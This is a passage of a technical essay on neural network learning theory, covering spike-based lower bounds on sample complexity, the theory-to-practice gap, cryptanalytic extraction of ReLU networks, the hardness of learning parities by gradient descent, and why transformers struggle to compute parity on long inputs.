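This function is zero up to x = 0.4, rises to 1 at 0.5, returns to zero at 0.6 and then keeps falling. Applying another ReLU removes the negative part and leaves a spike 0.2 wide. Replacing 10 with a larger number M, and adjusting the other constants to match, gives a spike of width 2/M.

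With d inputs, the first hidden layer computes the pieces of one such function for each input. The second hidden layer adds the d functions, subtracts d − 1 and applies the ReLU. Each function is at most 1, so the result is positive only if all of them are positive. With two inputs, for example, the value at the centre is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either input is 1/M or more from its value at the centre, the result is at most 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The spike therefore lies inside a cube with sides of 2/M, which can be centred anywhere.

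A very narrow spike needs steep slopes, which seem impossible when the weights are limited. The network can still produce one by making a low spike first and amplifying it. In the example with 45 neurons per layer, the second hidden layer can produce 45 copies of a spike that is 2/M high. Each neuron in the next layer adds the 45 copies with a weight of 2, which multiplies the height by 90. This happens five times in the remaining layers, for a total factor of about 5.9 billion. A spike with a height of 1/1024 can therefore be less than 2 × 10^−13 wide. One more layer would allow a spike of the same height to be 90 times narrower, which is why the bound grows exponentially with depth.

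### Why the queries miss it

Suppose the target is either zero everywhere or a single spike, pointing up or down, that is zero outside some cube. Until a query lands inside the cube, the learner gets the same answers as it would for the zero function, so choosing later queries based on earlier answers does not help.

If the spikes are 0.02 wide, a unit square has room for 2,500 of them without overlap, and a 15-dimensional unit cube has room for about 3 × 10^25. A learner with fewer queries than there are places leaves at least one place unchecked. It returns the same function whether a spike there points up or down, so in one of the two cases its error at the spike's centre is at least the spike's height. Choosing queries at random helps little, because if the spike is equally likely to be in any place and the learner can check only half of them, it will miss the spike at least half the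 time.

Learning fails here because the training examples all miss the spike. A network that outputs zero everywhere fits them perfectly, so the training loss doesn't reveal the error, and a better optimiser wouldn't help. But a learner that knew which cube contains the spike could find it with a few queries.

The size of the bound depends heavily on how the weights are limited. Suppose c = 2 instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, which is closer to what common penalties on large weights do. Ω then falls to c^L/24, and the example needs about 7 × 10^15 samples instead of 10^160. For an error of 1/10, the bound is less than one sample, so it rules nothing out. When the limit applies to each weight separately, even an error of 1 requires about 10^115 samples. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that with strong regularisation the exponential growth appears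 only at very fine accuracies.

They also describe a method that does reach uniform accuracy. It queries a regular grid and gives every other input the value at a nearby grid point. It uses only one property of the target, a limit on how steep a network with such weights can be. Its sample size grows with 1/ε, c and L in the same way as the lower bound, although a wide gap between the two remains in high dimensions. Knowing that the target is a network, rather than some other function with the same maximum slope, therefore helps surprisingly little in the worst case.

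### Average error and worst error

A missed spike hardly affects the average error, because in 15 dimensions a cube with sides of 1/10 takes up only 10^−15 of the space. If the learner just has to make the mean squared error small, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with d. This is because the number of samples depends on the logarithm of the number of noticeably different networks, as it does for finite classes in PAC learning. This guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting network, which may take too long in practice.

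A trained network's worst error can be much larger than its average error, even on a function of one variable. Berner and colleagues trained a network with 22 layers of 50 neurons on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

A larger experiment used 40 random five-layer target networks with one input and another 40 with three inputs. Other networks were trained on 100 to 100,000 samples of each target, with varying widths, batch sizes and random seeds, for 8,640 runs in all. The worst error was clearly larger than the average error throughout, and with one input it seemed to stop improving as the samples increased. In the hardest case with one input and 100 samples, the best training setup had an average error of 0.00024 and a worst error of 0.0027. The large errors came from narrow spikes in the target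 that fell between samples, much as in the proof.

These experiments support the mechanism but not the enormous numbers, which arise only with more inputs. They also suggest that random targets are much easier to learn than the worst ones. For this architecture and 100 samples, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.21 on some target, about 80 times the error measured in the experiment.

Whether the worst error matters depends on how people use the network. A region of inputs that was rare in training may become common later. Berner and colleagues mention this kind of distribution shift, as well as the numerical solution of physical equations and security uses such as face recognition. The argument about spikes also applies to testing, because a trained network may give the right answer on every test input and still contain a spike that none of them hit.

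### The theory-to-practice gap

The theorem with explicit numbers followed an earlier one about rates, from *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021). The earlier theorem concerns functions that networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α) for every n. When α is large, even small networks approximate the function well. Since a network with n weights has n numbers to determine, one might hope that m samples would give an error of about m^(−α).

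They proved that this hope fails. If the networks have at most ℓ layers, with ℓ at least 3, and a fixed limit on each weight, the best uniform error that any method can guarantee falls roughly as m^(−β), where

β = (1/d) · α / (α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋)

and ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d. With α = 10, d = 10 and ℓ = 3, β is 1/11. Halving the error then takes 7 per cent more weights but 2,048 times as many samples. If there is no limit on the number of layers, β is zero, so no power of m describes the improvement. Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter had earlier found in experiments that trained networks fall short of the theoretical approximation rates, and had named this the theory-to-practice gap.

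Polynomials do not have this gap between approximation and learning from samples. In one variable, m samples determine a polynomial of degree below m exactly. More generally, for functions that polynomials approximate well, the best sample-based methods achieve the rate that the number of coefficients suggests. A polynomial that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere, so it cannot be zero except for a spike that the samples miss. Grohs and Voigtlaender therefore advise against deep learning when a problem needs high uniform accuracy and the only thing known about the target is that networks approximate it well.

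The gap is milder for the root-mean-square error, where Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that β can approach 1/2 or more when α is large, whatever the number of inputs, but cannot exceed 3/2. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, lowered this ceiling to 1/2 + 1/d. Their proof places a single spike at random. For any m sample points, a random location has at least an even chance of differing from each of them by more than m^(−1/d)/4 in some coordinate. A spike that avoids every sample can therefore fill a fraction of the space proportional to 1/m, and missing it causes a root-mean-square error proportional to its height divided by √m. With many inputs, a tenfold cut in the guaranteed error takes nearly a hundred times as many samples, even if a network needs very few extra weights to represent the target that accurately.

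Grohs and colleagues extended the result to neural operators, which are networks whose input is itself a function. An example is a network that takes the temperature at every point of a rod and predicts the temperatures an hour later. For these infinite-dimensional inputs, the ceiling on β becomes 1/2 for the root-mean-square error and zero for the uniform error. They conclude that the obstacle is the limited information in the samples, not what the networks can represent. Querying the target's derivatives does not help, because the derivatives of a spike are also zero outside its cube. It is an open question whether measurements that depend on the whole function, such as its average, would avoid the bound. The proofs rely on the ReLU, and no such gap is known for the smooth activation functions that neural operators often use.

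### Networks that can be copied

All these theorems concern the worst case, and Berner and colleagues leave open how common the hard targets are. They also concede that knowing more about the target can remove the problem. For example, if polynomials approximate the target well, a learner can fit a polynomial and then write it as a network. This method fixes most of the weights in advance, so it has little in common with ordinary training.

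Some networks are easy to recover from queries even without such knowledge. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack that copies a ReLU network of known architecture from its exact outputs. The network's output is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where some neuron switches between zero and a positive value. The attack finds these switches in the first layer and calculates each neuron's weights from the change in slope. It then removes that layer from the problem and repeats the procedure on the next. For a network with 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and 4,020 weights, about 370,000 queries produced a copy with a worst error of about 7 × 10^−13. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a faster attack that works on an image classifier with eight hidden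 layers and about 1.2 million weights.

The smaller network has two hidden layers, so its architecture could represent a spike. In a spike network, the second hidden layer outputs zero everywhere outside the cube, so queries there can't detect any of the switches in the first layer. With the smaller network's actual weights, queries could evidently find the switches.

Depth matters because a network with one hidden layer and two or more inputs cannot confine a spike to a small cube. It can make a narrow ridge, but the ridge runs across the whole input space. The number of queries needed to hit it therefore grows in proportion to one over its width, rather than to that number raised to the power d, where d is the number of inputs. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) proves that any such network can be learned efficiently from queries alone.

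Deeper trained networks can have neurons that queries rarely switch between on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, studied attacks that use only the predicted class. They trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and measured how often each neuron was on for random inputs. For the neuron in each layer that was closest to always on or always off, the probability of the rarer state fell exponentially with depth. An earlier attack needs queries that switch every neuron, so the number of queries can also grow exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues avoid this by treating the neurons that almost never switch as permanently on or off. On random inputs, the resulting copy gives the same answers as the original with overwhelming probability, but it can still differ on the rare inputs where one of those neurons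 switches.

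## Parity and gradient descent

Parity functions are hard to learn by gradient descent because the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target, even though a small network can compute any parity and a small sample is enough to identify the right one. This differs from a narrow spike, which is hard to learn because the training examples miss it.

A parity on d bits tells whether the number of ones among a set S of k relevant bits is even or odd. Writing the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1 simplifies the algebra, because the parity is then the product of the relevant bits, which is +1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number. The full parity has k = d. Most of the theory assumes that all 2^d inputs are equally likely and that the only label is the parity itself. Transformers raise further questions because they can read inputs of varying length and write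 out intermediate steps.

### A small network and a few examples

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU neurons. The construction works because a parity depends only on the sum s of its relevant bits. For three bits, the network is

ReLU(4 − s) − 4·ReLU(2 − s) + 8·ReLU(−s) − 12·ReLU(−2 − s).

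| Number of ones | s | ReLU(4 − s) | ReLU(2 − s) | ReLU(−s) | ReLU(−2 − s) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

As s falls, one more neuron switches on between each pair of neighbouring values and reverses the slope of the output. For k bits, the constants run from k + 1 down to −k + 1 in steps of two, and the output weights are 1, −4, 8, −12 and so on, up to 4k in magnitude. A parity of 50 bits therefore needs 51 neurons and no weight larger than 200.

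Few examples are needed because a parity is a linear function in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Go back to writing bits as 0 and 1, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be unknown numbers that are 1 for relevant bits and 0 for the others. The label of an input b is c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + c₃b₃, with 1 meaning odd. Three examples give three equations:

- The input 110 has label 1, so c₁ + c₂ = 1.
- The input 011 has label 1, so c₂ + c₃ = 1.
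- The input 111 has label 0, so c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0.

Adding the top equation to the bottom one cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the top one gives c₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of the first and third bits. This procedure is Gaussian elimination, and for d bits it takes about d³ elementary operations. Random inputs are sometimes redundant, but with d + 10 examples the chance that more than one parity fits is below one in a thousand.

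Elimination depends on correct labels. If a small random fraction of them are wrong, the equations contradict one another. Researchers believe that every method of finding the k relevant bits then needs a number of steps that grows as d to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

### What training does instead

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained a network on pictures of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, which can represent this function because one layer can reduce the count of black squares to a number from 0 to 13 with the same parity, and the next can compute that parity. Stochastic gradient descent fitted all 1,000 training images, but the network did no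 better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 180 images to learn the same function.

In this experiment the network memorised its training set, much as image classifiers memorise random labels. A network cannot do this if it gets fresh examples at every step. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, used fresh examples at every step to train larger networks on the full parity of 50 bits. With Gaussian initial weights, accuracy on new inputs stayed at chance. More data would not obviously help, since the supply of examples was already unlimited.

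### Why averages hide the target

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. This is because their product is a parity over the bits relevant to exactly one of them, and every parity with at least one relevant bit is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 relevant bits is therefore right on exactly half of all inputs, no better than random guessing, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is nearly correct.

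This is a problem for gradient descent because a gradient is an average over the data. Write N for the network's output, y for the label and E for the average over inputs. With the squared loss, the gradient for a weight θ is

2·E[N·g] − 2·E[y·g], where g = ∂N/∂θ

is the rate at which the output on each input changes with θ. Only E[y·g] depends on the target. It is the correlation between g and the target parity. Since different parities have zero correlation, they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of g's correlations with all 2^d of them add up to E[g²], as in Pythagoras's theorem. If g is never larger than 1, the average squared correlation is at most 1/2^d. For 50 bits, a typical correlation is then at most about 3 × 10^−8, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is the target. To detect a signal that small above the random variation between samples, each step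 would have to average about 10^15 examples.

A single labelled example is far more informative because it rules out half of the parities that are still possible. Elimination uses this information, but averaging over many examples loses nearly all of it.

### The statistical-query lower bound

Michael Kearns turned this argument into a theorem in 1998. A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns a number within some tolerance τ of the average of φ over the data. The algorithm can make many such queries but never sees an individual example. Gradient descent on the expected loss roughly fits this description, because each component of the gradient is an average that a query can estimate after rescaling.

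Since y is always +1 or −1, every query has the form a(x) + y·b(x), and only the second term depends on the target. An oracle that always returns the average of a(x), as if the labels were coin tosses, is within the tolerance for every parity whose correlation with b is at most τ. By the Pythagorean argument, fewer than 1/τ² parities have a larger correlation, so each query rules out fewer than 1/τ² candidates. There are 2^d candidates, so the learner needs roughly τ²·2^d queries. With 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is more than a billion. If the learner knows that only k bits are relevant, and k is small, the number of candidates falls to the order of d^k, and the number of queries falls too. About k·log d examples then contain enough information to identify the target.

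Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses in using this bound to explain what happens in practice. First, the oracle can choose its errors to mislead the learner, whereas gradient descent gets either the exact average or an estimate with random errors, which do not systematically cancel a small signal. Second, the bound guarantees only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so it does not explain why any particular parity should be hard. For example, an algorithm that always returns the full parity learns that target without any queries, yet ordinary networks fail on it.

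Abbe and Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, address part of the second weakness with a symmetry argument. If a fully connected network draws all its initial weights independently from the same distribution, training treats all input bits alike. A network that can learn one parity of 25 bits out of 50 can therefore learn all 1.3 × 10^14 of them equally well, so the bound for large families of targets applies to each one. The argument doesn't cover the parity of all 50 bits, because there is only one. Abbe and Boix-Adserà left open the problem of proving that networks with Gaussian initial weights fail to learn it.

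### A proof for one fixed parity

Shoshani and Shamir solved a version of this problem for networks with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons. Their loss is minus the average product of the output and the label. It is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity. Training starts from independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ. Each of the T steps follows the exact gradient of the expected loss, with step size η, and then adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Their main theorem (Theorem 2) holds for every fixed parity with

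k ≥ 72·ln(6ndσ) and k ≥ 72·ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)),

provided that d is at least 30. With probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18),

the loss after T steps is within e^(−k/18) of zero. Theorem 1 is the construction with k + 1 neurons, so the failure has nothing to do with what the network can represent.

The proof starts from a single neuron. Ignoring its constant, a neuron with weights w is on when w·x is positive. The gradient for its weights consists of averages of the form

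f_S(w) = E[p_S(x)·1(w·x > 0)],

where p_S is the parity of the bits in S and the last factor is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. (In the gradient itself, S has one bit more or one bit fewer than the target's set.) Such a correlation with a parity is called a Fourier coefficient. Theorem 3 shows that, for Gaussian w, the average of f_S(w)² is below 6e^(−k/4). For the 169 squares of the grid experiment, the typical coefficient is therefore below 2 × 10^−9.

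To prove Theorem 3, Shoshani and Shamir write the square as an average over two independent inputs, x and z. Averaging over w first gives the probability that both inputs activate the neuron. A Gaussian w is equally likely to point in any direction, so this probability depends only on the angle between x and z. They expand it in powers of x·z/d and multiply by the two parities. Every power below k then averages to zero, because each of its terms lacks at least one relevant bit. That bit remains in the product from the parity and is equally often +1 and −1. The remaining powers contribute an exponentially small amount.

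However, the gradient is larger at some weights. If w is 1 on the relevant bits and 0 on the others, the coefficient can shrink as slowly as a power of 1/k, so a network that started there would have a usable gradient. The rest of the proof shows that training almost never reaches such weights. It compares the real procedure with a hypothetical one that treats any gradient shorter than e^(−k/18) as zero. The noise at each step is so much larger than these gradients that both procedures give nearly the same distribution of weights. The hypothetical procedure is a random walk until it enters a region with a larger gradient. At any given step, a random walk has a probability of at most e^(−k/18) of being in such a region, so it is unlikely to find one in T steps. A random walk is also very unlikely to end at weights that make the network's output correlate with the parity.

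The theorem identifies a convincing mechanism, but its constants prevent it from predicting the size at which training starts to fail. For the full parity with σ = 1 and the narrowest network in the construction (n = k + 1), the two conditions require at least 1,186 bits for a single training step and at least 1,864 bits for 10,000 steps. A smaller σ relaxes the conditions, but with 10,000 steps the stated probability is positive only if k is at least 166. In experiments, the network of Abbe and colleagues already failed at 50 bits. When the theorem does apply, its conclusion is extreme, keeping the loss within about 10^−45 of zero at 1,864 bits.

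The theorem is also limited to a narrow kind of training. The proof requires the distribution of the weights to stay nearly the same in all directions, and the squared loss can break this symmetry in a network with several neurons. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove failure only for a single neuron. If k is even and at least 4, some single neuron has a loss at least 1/(8k²) below the trivial value of 1, but training reduces the loss below 1 by only an exponentially small amount. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because the noise in that method depends on the current weights. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad range of architectures under both methods.

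Abbe and colleagues prove a similar result about accuracy. If at least half of the bits are relevant and the initial weights are Gaussian, noisy gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer stays exponentially close to 50 per cent accuracy unless the network, the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large. They prove this by showing that training on the parity is almost indistinguishable from training on coin-toss labels.

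### Initial weights of +1 and −1

The same paper shows that a different random start makes the full parity easy to learn. If every hidden weight starts as +1 or −1 with equal probability, a neuron's correlation with the parity is no longer tiny. For example, with three bits and w = (1, 1, 1), the neuron is on for the input with no ones, which has parity +1, and for the three inputs with a single one, which have parity −1. Its Fourier coefficient is (1 − 3)/8 = −1/4. For 169 bits, the coefficient's size is still about 0.03, more than ten million times the typical value for Gaussian weights. The signs in w do not affect this size, because flipping a weight's sign has the same effect as flipping the corresponding bit.

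One step of gradient descent is enough to use this signal. Suppose the output weights start at zero and training changes only them. After one step, each neuron's output weight is proportional to the correlation between that neuron and the target. The sign of this correlation depends on the parity of the neuron's own weights. Averaged over the random w, the network's output is then a positive multiple of the parity of the input. Abbe and colleagues prove that the output has the correct sign on every input when the number of neurons is of order d⁴, or of order d² if the activation function is a ReLU capped at 5. Parities that leave out a fixed number of bits need more neurons, but the number is still polynomial.

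The effect is sensitive to noise in the initial weights. For the full parity, Abbe and colleagues prove that learning still works with added Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is up to about 1/d, and that it fails when the standard deviation is above some constant. What happens in between is unknown. In experiments with noise of 0.1 or 0.2, networks learned to some extent on 50-bit inputs but not on longer ones.

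Discrete initial weights are not enough either. Training on 50 bits failed with weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, and also when a half, a third or a fifth of the weights started at zero and the rest at +1 or −1. A neuron with a zero weight ignores one of the bits, so its output has no correlation with the full parity. Weights of equal magnitude suit a target that treats all bits equally, so starting with them in effect builds in knowledge of the target. They do not help with a parity of 25 bits out of 50, where the symmetry argument of Abbe and Boix-Adserà still applies.

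### Few relevant bits

Gradient descent also learns sparse parities, which have only a few relevant bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of d = 10, 20 or 30, using fresh examples at every step. In their fifteen main configurations, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, for every loss, type of initial weights and batch size they tried. The number of steps grew roughly as d to a power proportional to k, written d^O(k), which is close to the statistical-query limit.

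In most of these runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Several observations count against random search as the explanation, even though this pattern looks like a search that eventually gets lucky. A random search is most likely to succeed at the beginning, but none of a million runs finished early. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Beyond a certain width, wider networks also stopped getting faster, although in a random search they would try more guesses at once.

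Barak and colleagues attribute the progress to a difference between gradients, which they call a Fourier gap. Consider a neuron whose initial weights are all 1, with two relevant bits out of 31 and the loss that Shoshani and Shamir use. The gradient for a relevant weight is the correlation between the neuron's on-off pattern and the other relevant bit, which is about 0.072 in size. For an irrelevant weight, it is the correlation with a parity of three bits, which is about 0.0025. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the two relevant weights 29 times as far as the others. With k relevant bits out of d, the gradients are correlations with parities of k − 1 bits for relevant weights and k + 1 bits for irrelevant ones. The gap shrinks as d^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples.

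The accuracy hardly changes during this process because a parity needs all its relevant bits. Barak and colleagues proved this for an idealised network whose output is a product of k sums, each over a separate group of input bits. When d is large and there are three or more relevant bits, one in each group, the network's error is at least 49 per cent for almost all of its training time. For ordinary networks, they tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily while the loss was flat, and it could be used to tell training on a parity from training on random labels.

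Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks requires initial weights of +1 or −1 and batches of at least about d^k examples. Training also succeeded in experiments with Gaussian initial weights and batches of one example, which the proof does not cover. The computation needed rises quickly with k. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, but about 10 billion ways to choose 10. On larger problems, the number of training steps grew faster than predicted by the power law fitted to the smaller ones.

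### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

Changing the distribution of training inputs can also make parities learnable. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach draw half of the examples uniformly. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. They take k to be odd, so the label in this half equals the relevant bits' shared value. Across the whole dataset, each relevant bit matches the label in 75 per cent of examples, and each irrelevant bit in 50 per cent. Averaging the product of a single bit and the label over the data therefore shows whether that bit is relevant.

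Daniely and Malach prove that the first gradient step gives some hidden neurons weights that nearly ignore the irrelevant bits and are almost equal on the relevant ones. The remaining steps find output weights that combine these neurons to compute the parity, much as in the network built by hand. The number of neurons and steps grows only polynomially with k. However, the theorem requires k to be at most a constant times d^(1/10). If that constant were 1, the theorem would cover a parity of 7 bits only for inputs of at least about 280 million bits.

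Even with the helpful examples, a linear model on any fixed list of features needs either a list exponentially long in k or exponentially large weights. In a related experiment, Daniely and Malach placed three random MNIST digits side by side and trained models to predict whether their sum was even or odd. A network with 512 hidden neurons reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, while linear models barely did better than chance. But with only three digits, the task is also close to a sparse parity, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the input distribution.

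### Initial alignment and simpler approximations

Changing the initial weights, the number of relevant bits or the inputs makes learning possible when it gives the gradient at the start a detectable correlation with the target. In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) turn a similar idea into a general condition. For each neuron, they take the squared correlation between its output and the target and average it over the random initial weights. The initial alignment is the largest of these averages.

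They prove that if the alignment shrinks faster than any power of 1/d, noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network cannot do noticeably better than chance in a polynomial number of steps. But the proof covers only an extended version of the target, with enough irrelevant bits added to the input that the relevant ones could be in many places. The hardness of the original target remained a conjecture, and full parity was one of the open cases. The 2025 result for Gaussian weights settles that case for one type of network and loss by measuring the alignment of the gradient instead of that of the neurons' outputs.

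*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) relates learning to what simpler models can approximate. In one of its results, the simpler models are weighted sums of a fixed list of features, with polynomial limits on the length of the list and the size of the weights. A statistical-query algorithm can learn a family of targets slightly better than chance if and only if a single such list can approximate every target in the family slightly better than chance. For parities of 3 bits out of 50, a list of all 19,600 products of three bits is enough. No list of polynomial length works for all parities, although a network with one hidden layer can represent each of them. For the full parity alone, a list containing only that parity is enough. The criterion therefore cannot show that a single fixed target is hard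 to learn, and neither can Kearns's bound.

Their other main result is that gradient descent can train a deep network to learn a target function only if a three-layer network can approximate that function at least slightly better than chance. Malach and colleagues allow the three-layer network's width to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and their proof requires activation functions smoother than the ReLU. One function that does not meet this condition alternates between +1 and −1 over 2^m equal intervals from 0 to 1. A network with m layers can represent it, but gradient descent from standard initial weights cannot learn it. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed, since parity meets it: one hidden layer is enough to compute parity.

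None of these obstacles applies to every form of stochastic gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon show that it can learn parities if the designer chooses the architecture and initial weights carefully enough. Such a network contains components for memory and computation, and training it can amount to running Gaussian elimination. This works when each step uses a single example, because the gradient then depends on that example's label instead of an average over many.

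## Parity in transformers

A fully connected network has a fixed number of inputs, so computing the parity of 50 bits and of 60 bits are separate problems for it. A transformer can apply the same weights to inputs of any length, so it can fail at parity in a new way, by answering correctly at the lengths in its training data but wrongly on longer inputs.

The transformer is the architecture behind today's large language models. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the input. At first, this vector encodes the symbol at that position and usually the position itself. In each layer, attention computes for every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the vectors. A small feed-forward network, the same at every position, then processes the result. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's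 entries from every entry, then divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network's answer comes from the final vector at a single position.

### Two layers are enough

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that computes the parity of a bit string of any length. The input has an extra symbol at position 0, where the network gives its answer. Let n be the number of symbols, including this one, and k the number of ones.

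1. Attention in the first layer weights all positions equally, so every position receives the fraction k/n.
2. The feed-forward network at position i compares k/n with i/n, which is part of the encoding of that position. It outputs 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else.
3. The second layer has two attention operations, one favouring odd positions and the other favouring even ones. The difference between their results is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

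For the input 101, the signal appears at position 2, so the answer is "even". The network made no errors in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits. However, its confidence falls as n, the string length, grows, because each average divides the signal by n. At n = 1,000, the probability it assigns to the right answer exceeds one half by less than one millionth. Layer normalisation with ε = 0 solves this problem because it can scale an arbitrarily small difference up to a fixed size.

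The encoding i/n is also unusual because it depends on the length of the whole input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes this dependence with a four-layer construction that needs no layer normalisation. It also looks up the position whose number equals the count of ones, and its output does not weaken on long inputs. But some numbers in its position encodings grow as the tenth power of the position, reaching 10^20 at position 100. The same paper proves that no one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths, so two layers is the minimum.

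### What training finds

Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to learn parity. Later results on short inputs are mixed. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trained separate networks for lengths from 4 to 30 bits, and some runs fitted parity almost exactly. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained a four-layer transformer on 65,536 examples of 8 bits each. Its accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent in all five runs. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so the examples were enough to determine the function, but training did not find it. The two experiments used different position encodings, and only the second restricted attention to earlier positions, so it is unclear why their results differed.

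Transformers fail more consistently on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Altabaa and colleagues also trained networks on 8 to 32 bits and tested them on up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five runs of each, and none of the networks remained accurate up to 256 bits. In earlier experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite, recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, learned parity easily and stayed correct on longer inputs. A recurrent network only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

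### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of a given length. The table shows the sensitivity of three functions on three bits. Majority is 1 if most of the bits are ones, and the first-bit function returns the first bit.

| Ones in the input | Number of such inputs | Parity | Majority | First bit |
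|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all 8 inputs | | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

For example, majority is 0 on the input 001. Flipping either 0 changes the output to 1, but flipping the 1 leaves it at 0, so the sensitivity is 2. On n bits, the average sensitivity is n for parity, 1 for the first bit and roughly proportional to √n for majority. At 101 bits, the three averages are 101, 1 and about 8. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity by proving that the average sensitivity of any function such a transformer computes grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

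### Why the weights for parity are fragile

Attention tends to make transformers insensitive to individual input bits. When it averages over n positions, each bit contributes about 1/n of the result, so flipping one bit hardly changes the output. A network can avoid this by concentrating its attention on a few positions, which works for the first-bit function. But parity depends on every position, so the network has to amplify small differences instead.

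Layer normalisation can amplify small changes in its input when the entries of a vector are nearly equal, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Hahn and Rofin measure this effect by the blow-up, the product of the largest amplification in each layer. They prove that the average squared blow-up, times a factor that grows with the size of the weights, must be at least about the average sensitivity divided by √n, where n is the input length. This lower bound does not grow with n for majority or the first bit, but it grows roughly as √n for parity, so longer inputs need larger weights or more amplification.

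Strong amplification makes a network fragile to small changes in its weights. Suppose that a vector is (0.001, −0.001) when the number of ones is odd and (−0.001, 0.001) when it is even. With ε = 0, layer normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a slight change in the weights adds 0.01 to the first entry, the two vectors become (0.011, −0.001) and (0.009, 0.001). Layer normalisation then turns both into (1, −1), so the information about parity is lost.

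Hahn and Rofin's main theorem is a general version of this. Take a transformer whose outputs are all +1 or −1, and change its weights by a random vector of length ρ. In the limit of long inputs, and then of small ρ, the mean squared change in the output is at least

(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. For parity this ratio is 1, which is also the error of a network that always outputs zero. For majority and the first bit it tends to zero, so the theorem predicts no fragility. The order of the limits matters. At a fixed length, the weights may tolerate small changes, but the size of the changes they tolerate shrinks as the inputs get longer. A network trained on short inputs can therefore have nearly the right weights, make no errors at those lengths and still fail on longer inputs.

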